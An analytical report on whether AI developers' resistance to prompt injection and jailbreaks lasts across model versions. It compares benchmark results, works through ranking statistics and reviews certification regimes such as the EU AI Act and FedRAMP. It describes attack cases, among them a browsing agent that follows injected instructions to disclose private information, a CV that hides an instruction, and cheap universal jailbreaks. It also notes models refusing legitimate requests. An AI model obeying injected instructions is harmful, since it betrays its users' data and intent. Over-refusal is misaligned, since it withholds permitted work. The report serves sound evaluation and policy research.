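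*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) took the second-hand figures from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card. They show GPT-6 Luna failing more often than GPT-5.6 Luna, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in the card that both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna improved substantially on their predecessors. One of the figures may be wrong, or the test may have changed. If the figure for GPT-6 Sol is right, its failure rate was about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's was 94% lower, but much of that gain may come from the change of tier, because Astra is a more capable and expensive model than GPT-6 Sol.

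### Why 3.77% and 20% can describe the same model

OpenAI's 96% resistance figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with Gray Swan's 20% break rate, because OpenAI counts single attacks and Gray Swan counts success within 15 attempts. If every scenario were equally hard and each attack had a 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.9623^15, or about 44%. Scenarios differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, and 20% is plausible.

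The same calculation doesn't work for Luna. A 2.94% success rate per attack could become at most 36% within 15 attempts, but Gray Swan's attacks broke Luna 43.9% of the time. The gap amounts to only about two of the benchmark's 28 scenarios, so it could be luck. But the ranking of the three sibling models is also reversed between the tests, with Luna the most robust in OpenAI's and by far the least robust in Gray Swan's. One possible but untested explanation is that all three models learned to recognise GPT-Red's attacks about equally well, while the larger ones were better at applying what they learned to attacks written by people.

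Results also vary widely among OpenAI's own tests. In one test from the GPT-6 card, an agent doing a browsing task could read a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples, GPT-6 Sol in 11%, and Astra and GPT-6 Luna in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. It lists the test under alignment, but the test closely resembles one for indirect injection, and a customer who knew only the 96% figure would not have expected the result.

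Gray Swan's outside benchmark provides weaker evidence than OpenAI's own tests that training on GPT-Red's attacks improves robustness. GPT-5.6 was the first generation trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, but in July GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better on the benchmark than GPT-5.5 had. The benchmark doesn't cover direct injection, where OpenAI had published its largest gains at that point. Its 28 scenarios are also too few to rule out a modest improvement, though a sixfold one would have been obvious.

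Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in every test, but by different amounts. Its failure rate was 18 times lower on OpenAI's indirect test but only about three times lower on Gray Swan's. The number of attempts explains little of this difference, because converting Gray Swan's rates to single attempts (again assuming equally hard scenarios) gives a ratio of only 3.5. In PromptArmor's FrontierBreach, the ratio was 4.4. A company that upgrades can therefore expect an improvement closer to fourfold than eighteenfold.

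In September, Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks for OpenAI, nearly the same number as the 1,804 it ran for Anthropic. If the two sets of attacks were equally hard, Astra's 8.5% would place it slightly ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash and behind both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. That ranking no longer depends only on figures Anthropic chose to publish.

### Do developers train to the test?

Gray Swan shares contest attacks with developers, so developers could be training on attacks much like those in its benchmark, even without intending to. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google collects attacks from its own red-teamers, automated attackers, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce and catalogue each new attack. A program then generates variants, and Google uses some for training and others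 for validation. If this process works as described, a contest attack that becomes public will probably end up in the training data.

The results are mostly evidence that OpenAI did not train its models specifically for Gray Swan's test. OpenAI had attacks from the contests and a copy of the arena, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score barely changed. Astra's score did improve, but by slightly less than it did on FrontierBreach, which uses attacks that PromptArmor found in real products. If OpenAI had trained Astra specifically on contest attacks, the gain should have been larger on Gray Swan's benchmark. Google's recent models also did well on both tests.

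OpenAI's own tests are more open to the criticism, since GPT-Red generated attacks for both training and testing. OpenAI partly addresses this in its jailbreak test, where half the prompts came from an attacker whose output it had kept out of the training data. Astra resisted 97.3% of the prompts about high-risk biology, so it resisted at least 94.6% of the held-out half, even if all its failures were there. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the full set, so at most 11.6% of the held-out half.

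This is good evidence that the training carried over to at least one unfamiliar attacker. It doesn't measure the size of the gain in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to break its earlier models, which lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI also chose the held-out attacker. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a smaller improvement in a test that included OpenAI's safeguards but used ordinary harmful requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

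### What helps a leader stay ahead

A developer that keeps its old attacks can test every new model against them. OpenAI did this with Astra, using jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and Google's catalogue serves the same purpose. Such tests make old weaknesses less likely to return unnoticed. Such a test would probably have caught the public jailbreak that DeepSeek-V4-Pro inherited from its predecessor.

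Training methods also carry over between versions. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, to find weaknesses in its browser agent. GPT-Red followed seven months later, and OpenAI trained Astra with a scaled-up version of the same approach. Reusing a method probably makes a developer's next model resemble its last one, but the connector results for GPT-5.5 show that it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

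Safeguards can accumulate in a similar way. In describing its preparations for Astra, OpenAI writes that it has strengthened its protections against cyberattacks with every launch since February 2026. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and for Astra it worked more on the model's own refusals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise covers model training, safeguards that run during use, monitoring after launch and action against accounts. A developer with several layers of safeguards can release a somewhat less robust model without making its product much easier to jailbreak, so a lead in robustness is more durable for products than for models on their own.

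Money also affects robustness. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of Astra's safeguards took about 200,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours, not counting the computing power for the attackers. Few companies can afford this much testing, so it probably helps the largest developers stay ahead of the rest. It gives Anthropic, Google and OpenAI much less of an advantage over one another, since all three can afford it.

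Experienced people may be another advantage. OpenAI hires the same outside red-teaming companies for successive launches, and they learn its policies and safeguards over time. An experienced in-house team probably helps too, but this is conjecture. Staff who move to a rival also take much of what they know with them.

### How rivals catch up

OpenAI has published the outline of GPT-Red's training, and Google's process has the same main steps of finding attacks, generating more of them and training on the results. Because the basic method is public, a rival can build its own attacker even though it can't copy GPT-Red itself.

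The contests may help the developers of the least robust models most, because developers that train on successful attacks will tend to learn more when there are more of them. Contestants in the second contest broke Gemini 2.5 Pro far more often than Opus 4.5, so Google got many more examples of what to fix than Anthropic did. It is unknown whether Google trained on them.

Google's Gemini is the best example of a rival catching up with Claude, although the cause of its improvement is uncertain. Gavish reported in an April 2026 post that training had made Gemini much better at ignoring injected instructions without making it less efficient at ordinary work, but gave no success rates. The post appeared a month after Gray Swan published the contest results that placed Gemini 2.5 Pro last, and five months before Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best score among Claude's rivals. Gemini 3 Pro had already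 improved on its predecessor in November 2025, so the work began well before the contest results were published.

Several of the defences Gavish describes protect Google's office software rather than the model itself. They include asking the user to confirm an action, cleaning up web addresses, and restricting which tools an agent can use in sequence. A tester who reaches Gemini through its API wouldn't normally encounter these. Google's rise in outside rankings is therefore more likely to come from changes to the model or filters on the API than from the defences in Gmail and Docs.

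### How a new version can lose ground

Developers also want their models to refuse fewer legitimate requests, which can make it easier for harmful ones to get through. The biology results in OpenAI's GPT-6 card fit this pattern. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of harmless biology requests that the model refused fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. The share of unsafe answers to the most severe requests rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.7%, and resistance to high-risk biology jailbreaks halved, from 11.5% to 5.8%.

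The next generation moved the other way. GPT-6 Sol refused 3.6% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of severe ones. SecureBio found a similar change with Astra, which allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are comparisons between products, not experiments, so they don't prove that reducing refusals caused the losses. The trade-off isn't fixed either, since Astra handled both harmless and harmful biology requests better than GPT-5.5. A similar shift could explain why Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable to persuasion, but that is a guess.

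A model can also improve against attackers while getting worse on ordinary requests. GPT-6 Sol resisted 79.8% of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.7% to 4.3% on difficult cybersecurity conversations drawn from real use. OpenAI calls this a modest regression and doesn't explain it.

Attackers can also eliminate a model's lead in robustness. In June, Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Opus 4.6 failed. In Anthropic's browser test two months earlier, attacks had succeeded against the same model in 80% of environments. The email assistant had explicit instructions not to reveal secrets, and the tests differ in many other ways, but the contrast shows how much the results depend on who is attacking. Willison credits the developers'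 training for the failure of the email attacks but advises against relying on it where an attack could do irreversible damage.

Opus 5 fell from second place to last among four Claude models when tested against the stronger version of Gray Swan's Shade, which is the clearest example of an attacker changing a ranking. Real attackers may plausibly also concentrate on whichever model leads, particularly if many companies choose it for its robustness. The tests so far show that better attackers can change the order, but they don't show that criminals target the leading model.

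### Siblings with different protection

Developers protect models in the same generation to different degrees. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna launched with the safeguards of the GPT-5.6 generation, while the more capable Astra got stronger ones. Matching safeguards to capabilities makes sense for catastrophic misuse, but it doesn't help a customer who chose Luna for its price and needs it to resist prompt injections.

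The models themselves also differ. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts each model resisted without the safeguards in three of the five categories of OpenAI's static test.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe violence | 38.0% | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
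| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

Astra was the most robust in every category, but Luna beat the more expensive GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. All three GPT-6 models did far better than the older models, so generation mattered more than tier on this test. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, tier mattered more than generation for GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models. Google's best result in September came from a model in its cheaper Flash tier, so smaller models aren't always less robust.

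### Changes under the same name

A product's robustness can change even when its version number doesn't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the company's safety documentation, describes two different models in use under the name GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT had a new version from August, while the programming tool Codex and ChatGPT Work still had the one from July. OpenAI distinguishes them by month, but a contract or certificate that named only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would cover both.

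OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model in ChatGPT, twice without changing its name. On difficult requests for sexual content, the model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 16.4% to 1.1% with the May update, then rose to 3.0% with the June update. On hateful content, the rate was zero until the June update and 3.5% after it. These tests used plain requests, not jailbreaks, and OpenAI cautions that scores vary somewhat between runs. But the drop from 16.4% to 1.1% is larger than many of the differences between numbered versions.

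OpenAI is even more cautious about the jailbreak results in that document. It describes them, including any regressions, as "directional rather than definitive", and expects the order of its models to change as it improves the test. A small drop or gain in these results is therefore weak evidence of whether an update made the model safer.

Safeguards can change faster than models. Google can block a new attack on its office software by editing a configuration, which Gavish describes as quicker than retraining. Two customers using the same version on the same day may also get different protection. OpenAI trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users it has flagged as high-risk, and it relaxes cybersecurity refusals for vetted security professionals. A tester with either kind of account would measure different protection from what most customers get.

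## How much reordering chance alone would produce

Rankings of developers can change or stay the same by chance. A test with few scenarios can rank two equally robust models in either order, and a handful of developers can land in the same order twice by coincidence. Similar rankings across versions are therefore evidence of a lasting order only to the extent that they agree more than chance would produce.

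### The rounds side by side

The table ranks only the six developers that have a clear place in at least three rounds of testing, so Amazon's first place in Cisco's conversations doesn't appear. It ranks each developer by its best model in the round.

| Round | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Meta | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contest, spring 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 5 | – |
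| Opus 4.5 launch chart, November 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Second contest, March 2026 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | – | 4 |
| LivePI, models of early 2026 | 1 | 3 | 4 | – | – | 2 |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, July 2026 | 1 | 3 | – | – | 2 | – |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, September 2026 | 1 | 3 | 2 | – | – | – |
| FrontierBreach, November 2026 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Jailbreaks: Cisco's conversations, May 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |
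| Jailbreaks: FAR.AI, July 2026 | Tied 1 | Tied 1 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Jailbreaks: Gray Swan's tracker, November 2026 | – | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |

The first seven rounds cover attacks on agents, mostly injections, but the first two also include attacks by the user. Google's models were anonymous in the first contest, but Gray Swan reports that five of the seven anonymous models beat xAI's Grok 2, so Google was probably third. The order for the launch chart is based on results at a hundred attempts. Cisco's row leaves out xAI because Conley and Chang found that turning on reasoning changed the result for xAI's model by 45 percentage points.

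Kendall's tau for each step between successive agent rounds, using only the developers in both, is as follows.

| Step | Developers in both | Pairs that kept their order | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contest to launch chart | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Launch chart to second contest | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Second contest to LivePI | 4 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 |
| LivePI to July benchmark | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| July to September benchmark | 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
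| September benchmark to FrontierBreach | 3 | 1 of 3 | −0.33 |

Of the 17 pairs, 14 kept their order. If every round had shuffled the developers at random, the six steps would have had 20,736 equally likely outcomes, and only 288 of those (1 in 72) keep 14 or more pairs in order. But this result depends on using the scores at a hundred attempts. At one attempt, Google is 0.1 points ahead of OpenAI on the launch chart. Using that order, 12 of the 17 pairs stay the same, and random shuffling would keep at least that many about one time in ten.

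Most of the agreement also comes from Anthropic. Without it, six pairs remain, and five of them kept their order (three if we use the launch chart's results for one attempt). Random shuffling would keep three in order on average. The record is therefore much better evidence that the same developer stays first than that the whole order stays the same.

Over a longer gap, the order looks close to random. The second contest and FrontierBreach share five developers, and only four of the ten pairs kept their order (tau = −0.2). Four of the six swaps involve Google, partly because the contest used an outdated Google model. Without Google, tau is 0.33.

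The jailbreak rounds are more consistent, but there is very little to compare. Google trailed both Anthropic and OpenAI in Cisco's test and again in FAR.AI's, and it trailed OpenAI in Gray Swan's tracker. Random ordering would produce this pattern one time in six.

### What so few developers can show

By chance alone, two developers would repeat their order half the time, and three would do so one time in six. Four developers can be ranked in 24 ways, so they would repeat their order one time in 24, just under the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau to 0.67, and four of the 24 orders have a tau at least that high. Chance would therefore produce at least as much agreement as there is between the second contest and LivePI one time in six, which is above the 5% threshold.

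A long run in first place is stronger evidence. With five developers and random ranks, the leader of one round has a 1 in 5 chance of leading the next and a 1 in 125 chance of leading the next three. Anthropic led the first contest and then five more rounds, for which the table lists three, five, four, three and three developers. The chance of leading all five of those later rounds at random is 1 in 540. This figure overstates the evidence for persistence because the count stops just before the round that Anthropic lost, but luck would still be a poor explanation if the rounds were independent.

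### Why the rounds are not independent

Gray Swan ran five of the six rounds that Anthropic won, and Anthropic published the results of three of those five. Of the two tests that neither company ran, Anthropic won LivePI and came third in FrontierBreach. LivePI covered five developers, so Anthropic would have had a one-in-five chance of winning it if the winner were picked at random.

The Gray Swan rounds also share attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes how the company built its first benchmark from up to five good attacks for each combination of model and scenario in the first contest, 4,700 in all. The benchmark therefore partly repeats the first contest. If that contest's participants happened to be bad at attacking Claude, the benchmark would also overstate Claude's robustness. Developers also receive attacks to train on, though Dziemian writes that Gray Swan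 holds some back to keep later tests meaningful.

In two of the six steps, the developers hadn't all released new models. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were in both the launch chart and the second contest, while Google's entry in the second contest was older than the one in the chart. OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.6 Sol in both July and September. Without these two steps, 10 of 13 pairs kept their order, and the chance that random ordering would do at least as well rises from 1 in 72 to 1 in 14.

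Shared training methods create a different kind of dependence between results. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured how similarly 20 open-weight models represent ordinary prompts internally in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. Jailbreaks that worked on one model tended to work on models that resembled it, and no pair of very similar models had weak transfer. A successor that closely resembles its predecessor will therefore probably resist many of the same attacks. This resemblance is a real reason for a ranking to last, unlike shared attackers, which can make a ranking appear to last when it doesn't. But it also means that several wins with closely related models are closer to one independent win than to several.

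### Best model or typical model

Ranking developers by their best model favours those that enter many models. In the first contest, OpenAI had six named entries, while xAI and Cohere had one each. Ranking by median model doesn't change the order of the six named developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, xAI, Meta and Mistral). Ranking by worst model drops OpenAI from second to fourth and swaps Meta with Mistral, which gives a tau of 0.6 against the best-model order. The choice of model within one contest can therefore reorder developers about as much as moving from the second contest to LivePI did. Anthropic is first by all three methods.

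The choice of model to represent each developer matters more in later rounds. GPT-6 Astra, which Gray Swan tested separately in September, did slightly better than Google's best model. If Astra represents OpenAI in September, the ranking reverses completely in the step to FrontierBreach, with a tau of −1 instead of −0.33.

F5, which sells network and security products, scores models on their resistance to common injections and jailbreaks. Six Claude models are in the top ten of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranging from first place to ninth. Ranked by their best models, the developers are in the order Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Alibaba. If Anthropic is ranked by Fable 5.1 instead of the cheaper Sonnet 5, it falls to last of the four, 0.01 points behind Alibaba. Third and ninth place are only 1.5 points apart on a scale where the leader scores 98, so most of these ranks mean little.

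Some changes on F5's list are much larger. In August, F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. On the later list, Grok 4.7 is third and Fable 5 is no longer in the top ten, either because its score fell or because F5 removed it.

### Two successes against five

When counts are small, chance alone can rank one model above another. In Anthropic's September computer-use test, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of the seven successes would be as likely to fall on one as on the other, like seven coin tosses. A split of five to two or more uneven, in either direction, occurs in 58 of the 128 possible sequences. The two-sided *p*-value, meaning the probability of a difference at least this large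 by chance, is therefore about 0.45. With two successes against Fable 5.1, *p* would fall below 0.05 only if at least ten attacks had succeeded against Opus 5.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the 2,800 attempts are 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Attempts at the same scenario tend to turn out alike, which multiplies the variance of the measured rate by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. All five successes against Opus 5 were in one scenario, which gives a *ρ* of about 0.02. That sounds negligible, but with 200 attempts per scenario it multiplies the variance by five. The 2,800 attempts are then worth about 560 independent ones, and the five successes are worth about one.

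Sampling error can't explain the widest gap in the first contest. Contestants broke Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking in 1,613 of 110,089 conversations and Llama 3.3 70B in 4,951 of 76,228. The difference is five percentage points, or 52 times its standard error (the typical size of a sampling error). If clustering multiplied the variance by 50, the difference would still be seven times its standard error.

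But large counts don't separate every pair. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in fourth and fifth place, had rates of 2.41% and 2.44% over more than 190,000 conversations, a difference with a *p* of about 0.65. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better with thinking than without it, and *p* for that difference is 0.004 if all conversations are independent. Clustering less than half as strong as in the Opus 5 example would raise that above 0.05.

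### Running the same prompt again

Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. Angell and colleagues sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to their models ten times each, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). Most prompts got the same score every time, but scores varied by at least 0.75 for about a quarter of the prompts and across the whole scale for nearly one in five.

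This variation matters most in small tests. Suppose a fifth of the prompts each have a 50% chance of succeeding on any run, and the rest always give the same result. The attack success rate would typically move by about two percentage points from one run to the next in a test with 100 prompts, and by about 0.2 points in a test with 10,000.

The models in Angell's study are much smaller than frontier models, but frontier agents are inconsistent too. When Gray Swan re-ran successful attacks from its second contest on the same models, many failed. The success rate for the Claude and GPT models was 50% or higher, so up to half of the attacks on them may have failed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* warns that running each attack once may give unreliable results.

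Judge models add errors of their own. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer, and proposes counting a jailbreak only if several separate verdicts are all "harmful".

A judge's errors can also hide real differences between models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those error rates hold for every model, a model that never gives an unsafe answer would still appear to fail 37.9% of the time. A true gap of 10 percentage points between two models would shrink to 4.6.

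Repeating a test doesn't correct for differences in settings. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed, turned off the randomness in the models' answers, and changed only a standing instruction that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. One attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. These are small, old models, and newer ones may be steadier. Still, two testers who set up the same model differently could each get repeatable results and disagree about its rank.

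### The data that would settle it

A decisive test would have the same people attack the same scenarios on models from several developers, over at least four generations. Five developers form 10 pairs, so comparing each of four generations with the next gives 30 comparisons of pair order. Random shuffling would preserve the order in 15 of them on average, and in 22 or more less than 5% of the time. The initial leader would stay first throughout by chance only 1 time in 125, and the test would avoid the overlaps that weaken Anthropic's record.

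A study could test all four generations in the same few weeks, using new attacks. PromptArmor has already done this with two generations. Repeating one test for years wouldn't work, because developers would learn to resist a fixed set of attacks, and CAISI argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. Five developers with four generations each make 20 models, which is manageable given that Gray Swan's first contest had 22. Access may be harder, because developers would have to keep old versions available.

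The test would also need to use the same model tier from each developer in every generation, keep settings fixed and run each attack several times. MLCommons treats its current benchmark as a trial run that measures how much variation comes from the attacks, requests, models and judges, so that it can decide how many of each the next version needs. A test of lasting robustness differences could also start with a small trial, to find out how many scenarios it takes to distinguish developers who rank next to each other.

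## What standards and certificates assume about versions

Nobody has run such a test, but governments and companies already rely on rules and certificates that treat robustness as lasting. A certificate for an organisation still applies after any number of new models, while one for an exact model version stops applying at the next update. Of the eight regimes in the table, only the two with adversarial tests designed for AI models (AIUC-1 and FAR.AI's) require anyone to use a set procedure to measure how well a model resists attack.

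| Regime | What it covers | Testing against attacks | What leads to a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | None required | The audit calendar |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | A system with a stated purpose | Robustness must be "appropriate", with no rate | A substantial modification |
| EU code for general-purpose models | A model and its versions | Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust", with no rate | A new model, or a material change in its risks |
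| FedRAMP | A cloud service | Conventional security tests | A significant change, plus regular reviews |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor picks | Adversarial tests, pass or fail | Each new quarter |
| FIPS 140 | An exact version of an encryption module | Checks against known correct answers | Nearly any change to the module |
| Common Criteria | An exact version of a product | Depends on the level of assurance | A major change |
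| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | A model as its developer serves it | A search for universal jailbreaks | A major new release |

### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check whether a company assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems, keeps records and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit every year. The standard sets no limit on attack success rates, and a point release, a new classifier or a different fallback model doesn't by itself trigger a new audit. A developer whose models became easier to jailbreak with every release could keep its certificate if it followed its own procedures and recorded the results.

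Auditing the organisation makes some sense because a developer's collection of old attacks and its training methods carry over from one model to the next. But the auditors examine management in general, not these particular practices. MLCommons has tried to connect the two by proposing a management cycle in which a company gets a baseline safety grade, applies publicly known jailbreaks and records how much worse its system does. An auditor would then have a number to examine, although it would come from attacks that every developer can prepare for.

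### Europe's high-risk systems

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applications. Suppose a company sells a recruiting tool built on a frontier model, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the tool to rank it first. Article 15 requires the tool to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and to resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its output, as this applicant is trying to do. But the article doesn't set a maximum success rate for such attacks or a number of attempts the tool must withstand.

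These numbers could come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that give a company a legal presumption of compliance if it follows them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first such standard only in October 2026. That standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, rather than the systems themselves.

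The delays were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Once they apply, the recruiting company will have to decide whether moving its tool to a newer model is a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. The Act defines this as a change that the company did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page is broader and includes any change that "may affect" compliance. Nearly every change of model would qualify under that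 wording, because nobody knows before testing whether a new model resists doctored CVs as well as the old one did. The Act's definition would let the company test the new model and conclude that nothing relevant had changed.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses almost the same case, in which the vendor of a recruiting tool replaces the underlying model and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. CERRE, a regulation think tank, published the paper with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Whether the change is a substantial modification depends partly on what the vendor anticipated in its first assessment, so vendors have a reason to describe their plans broadly. A vendor that promised always to use the developer's newest model might argue that it had planned every upgrade. A plan would be harder to abuse if it tied each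 upgrade to a test result, such as a maximum number of successful injections in a set of CVs.

Article 43(4) also exempts planned changes in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. This probably doesn't cover a new model version, because the recital describes such learning as automatic adaptation, whereas a developer trains and releases a new version deliberately.

A change of classifier might count as a substantial modification. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this, and Schnurr recommended that the guidelines list changes to safeguards separately, including new filter settings and safety thresholds. Fallbacks, which pass requests to an older model, are harder to classify. If the vendor described the fallback in its assessment, using it isn't a change. But a fallback that handles a tenth of the requests in one kind of work may handle nearly all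 of them in another, as happened with Fable 5.1.

Schnurr's hospital example has a similar gap. One vendor's system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another vendor's alarm uses that estimate to set how closely it monitors the patient afterwards. If the first vendor updates its system within the limits it had declared, the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. The combination would then be riskier, although neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. An agent that combines a model, a classifier and a fallback from different suppliers could get worse in the same way.

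When the law requires a new assessment, providers carry it out themselves for most of the listed uses, including recruitment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Schnurr adds that under the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification didn't affect. That works well for a kettle with a new plug, where the affected parts are easy to identify, but with a new AI model, the company would have to run the tests to find out which aspects had changed.

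### The code for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable models have separate duties under the Act, whether or not anyone uses their models for recruitment. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to meet these duties. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking given as an example. Google and xAI both signed the safety chapter in 2025. A year later, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 at an average cost of under $300 each. Because the code doesn't set a numerical threshold, it is hard to tell whether the two companies broke their promise or whether "sufficiently robust" allows more than most readers would expect.

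The code deals with versions more carefully than the high-risk rules do. Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes each version on the market and how their safeguards differ. The report must also compare test scores across versions and state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold.

The code also sets out two levels of testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The developer must complete a full assessment before a model goes on the market and again after certain changes. It runs lighter tests at trigger points that it defines, for example by time, computing power or who has access. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report if something materially undermines its case for the model's safety, such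 as further training that changed what the model can do. For its most capable models, updates are due at least every six months, with some exceptions. A point release, a weaker classifier or a less robust fallback could each require an update, but the developer is the first to judge whether the change is material.

The code lets a developer rely on the assessment of an earlier model if it can justify that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than that reference model. The developer then doesn't have to give outside evaluators the same access. This is reasonable if the new model is as robust as the earlier one, but a small change in version number doesn't show that it is. For instance, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to a smaller share of harmful requests than Fable 5 did when people used the models through the API.

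Signatories to the code also agree not to train their models on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' test runs unless the evaluators expressly permit it. Repeating a test under this rule would give more trustworthy results than repeating one whose attacks go to the developers afterwards, as Gray Swan's contest attacks do.

The code, however, covers only catastrophic risks, mainly from weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. Most prompt injections fall outside it, as do smaller changes such as GPT-5.5 Instant's varying answers to requests for sexual content. The code also gives developers less legal certainty than harmonised standards would. European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance, and that by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models.

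### What US agencies buy

US federal rules mostly cover products. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for government use, authorises a service within a defined boundary. In August 2025 it began prioritising AI chat services for federal workers. Its assessors check security controls such as encryption and access management, but FedRAMP sets no maximum attack success rate for the model.

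In rules introduced in 2025, FedRAMP distinguished routine changes to a service from "adaptive" and "transformative" ones, and required the closest scrutiny for transformative changes. These categories suit cloud security, but a new model behind the same chat window may leave logins, encryption and data storage unchanged. A provider could plausibly treat a point release or a new fallback as a modest change, even if prompt injections succeeded far more often afterwards. A change of classifier would be more likely to count as a larger change if the provider had listed the classifier among its security controls.

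The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, addressed AI purchases in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22. It told agencies to seek advance notice from vendors of new AI features or components, and to provide for continued testing. It let agencies choose the tests and didn't set an attack success rate.

An AI product's underlying model can change during a single contract. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, arranged for agencies to get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for one dollar per agency. Within that year, OpenAI's flagship model went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. An agency that had checked GPT-5's robustness before signing up would have known little about the robustness of the model its staff were using by the end.

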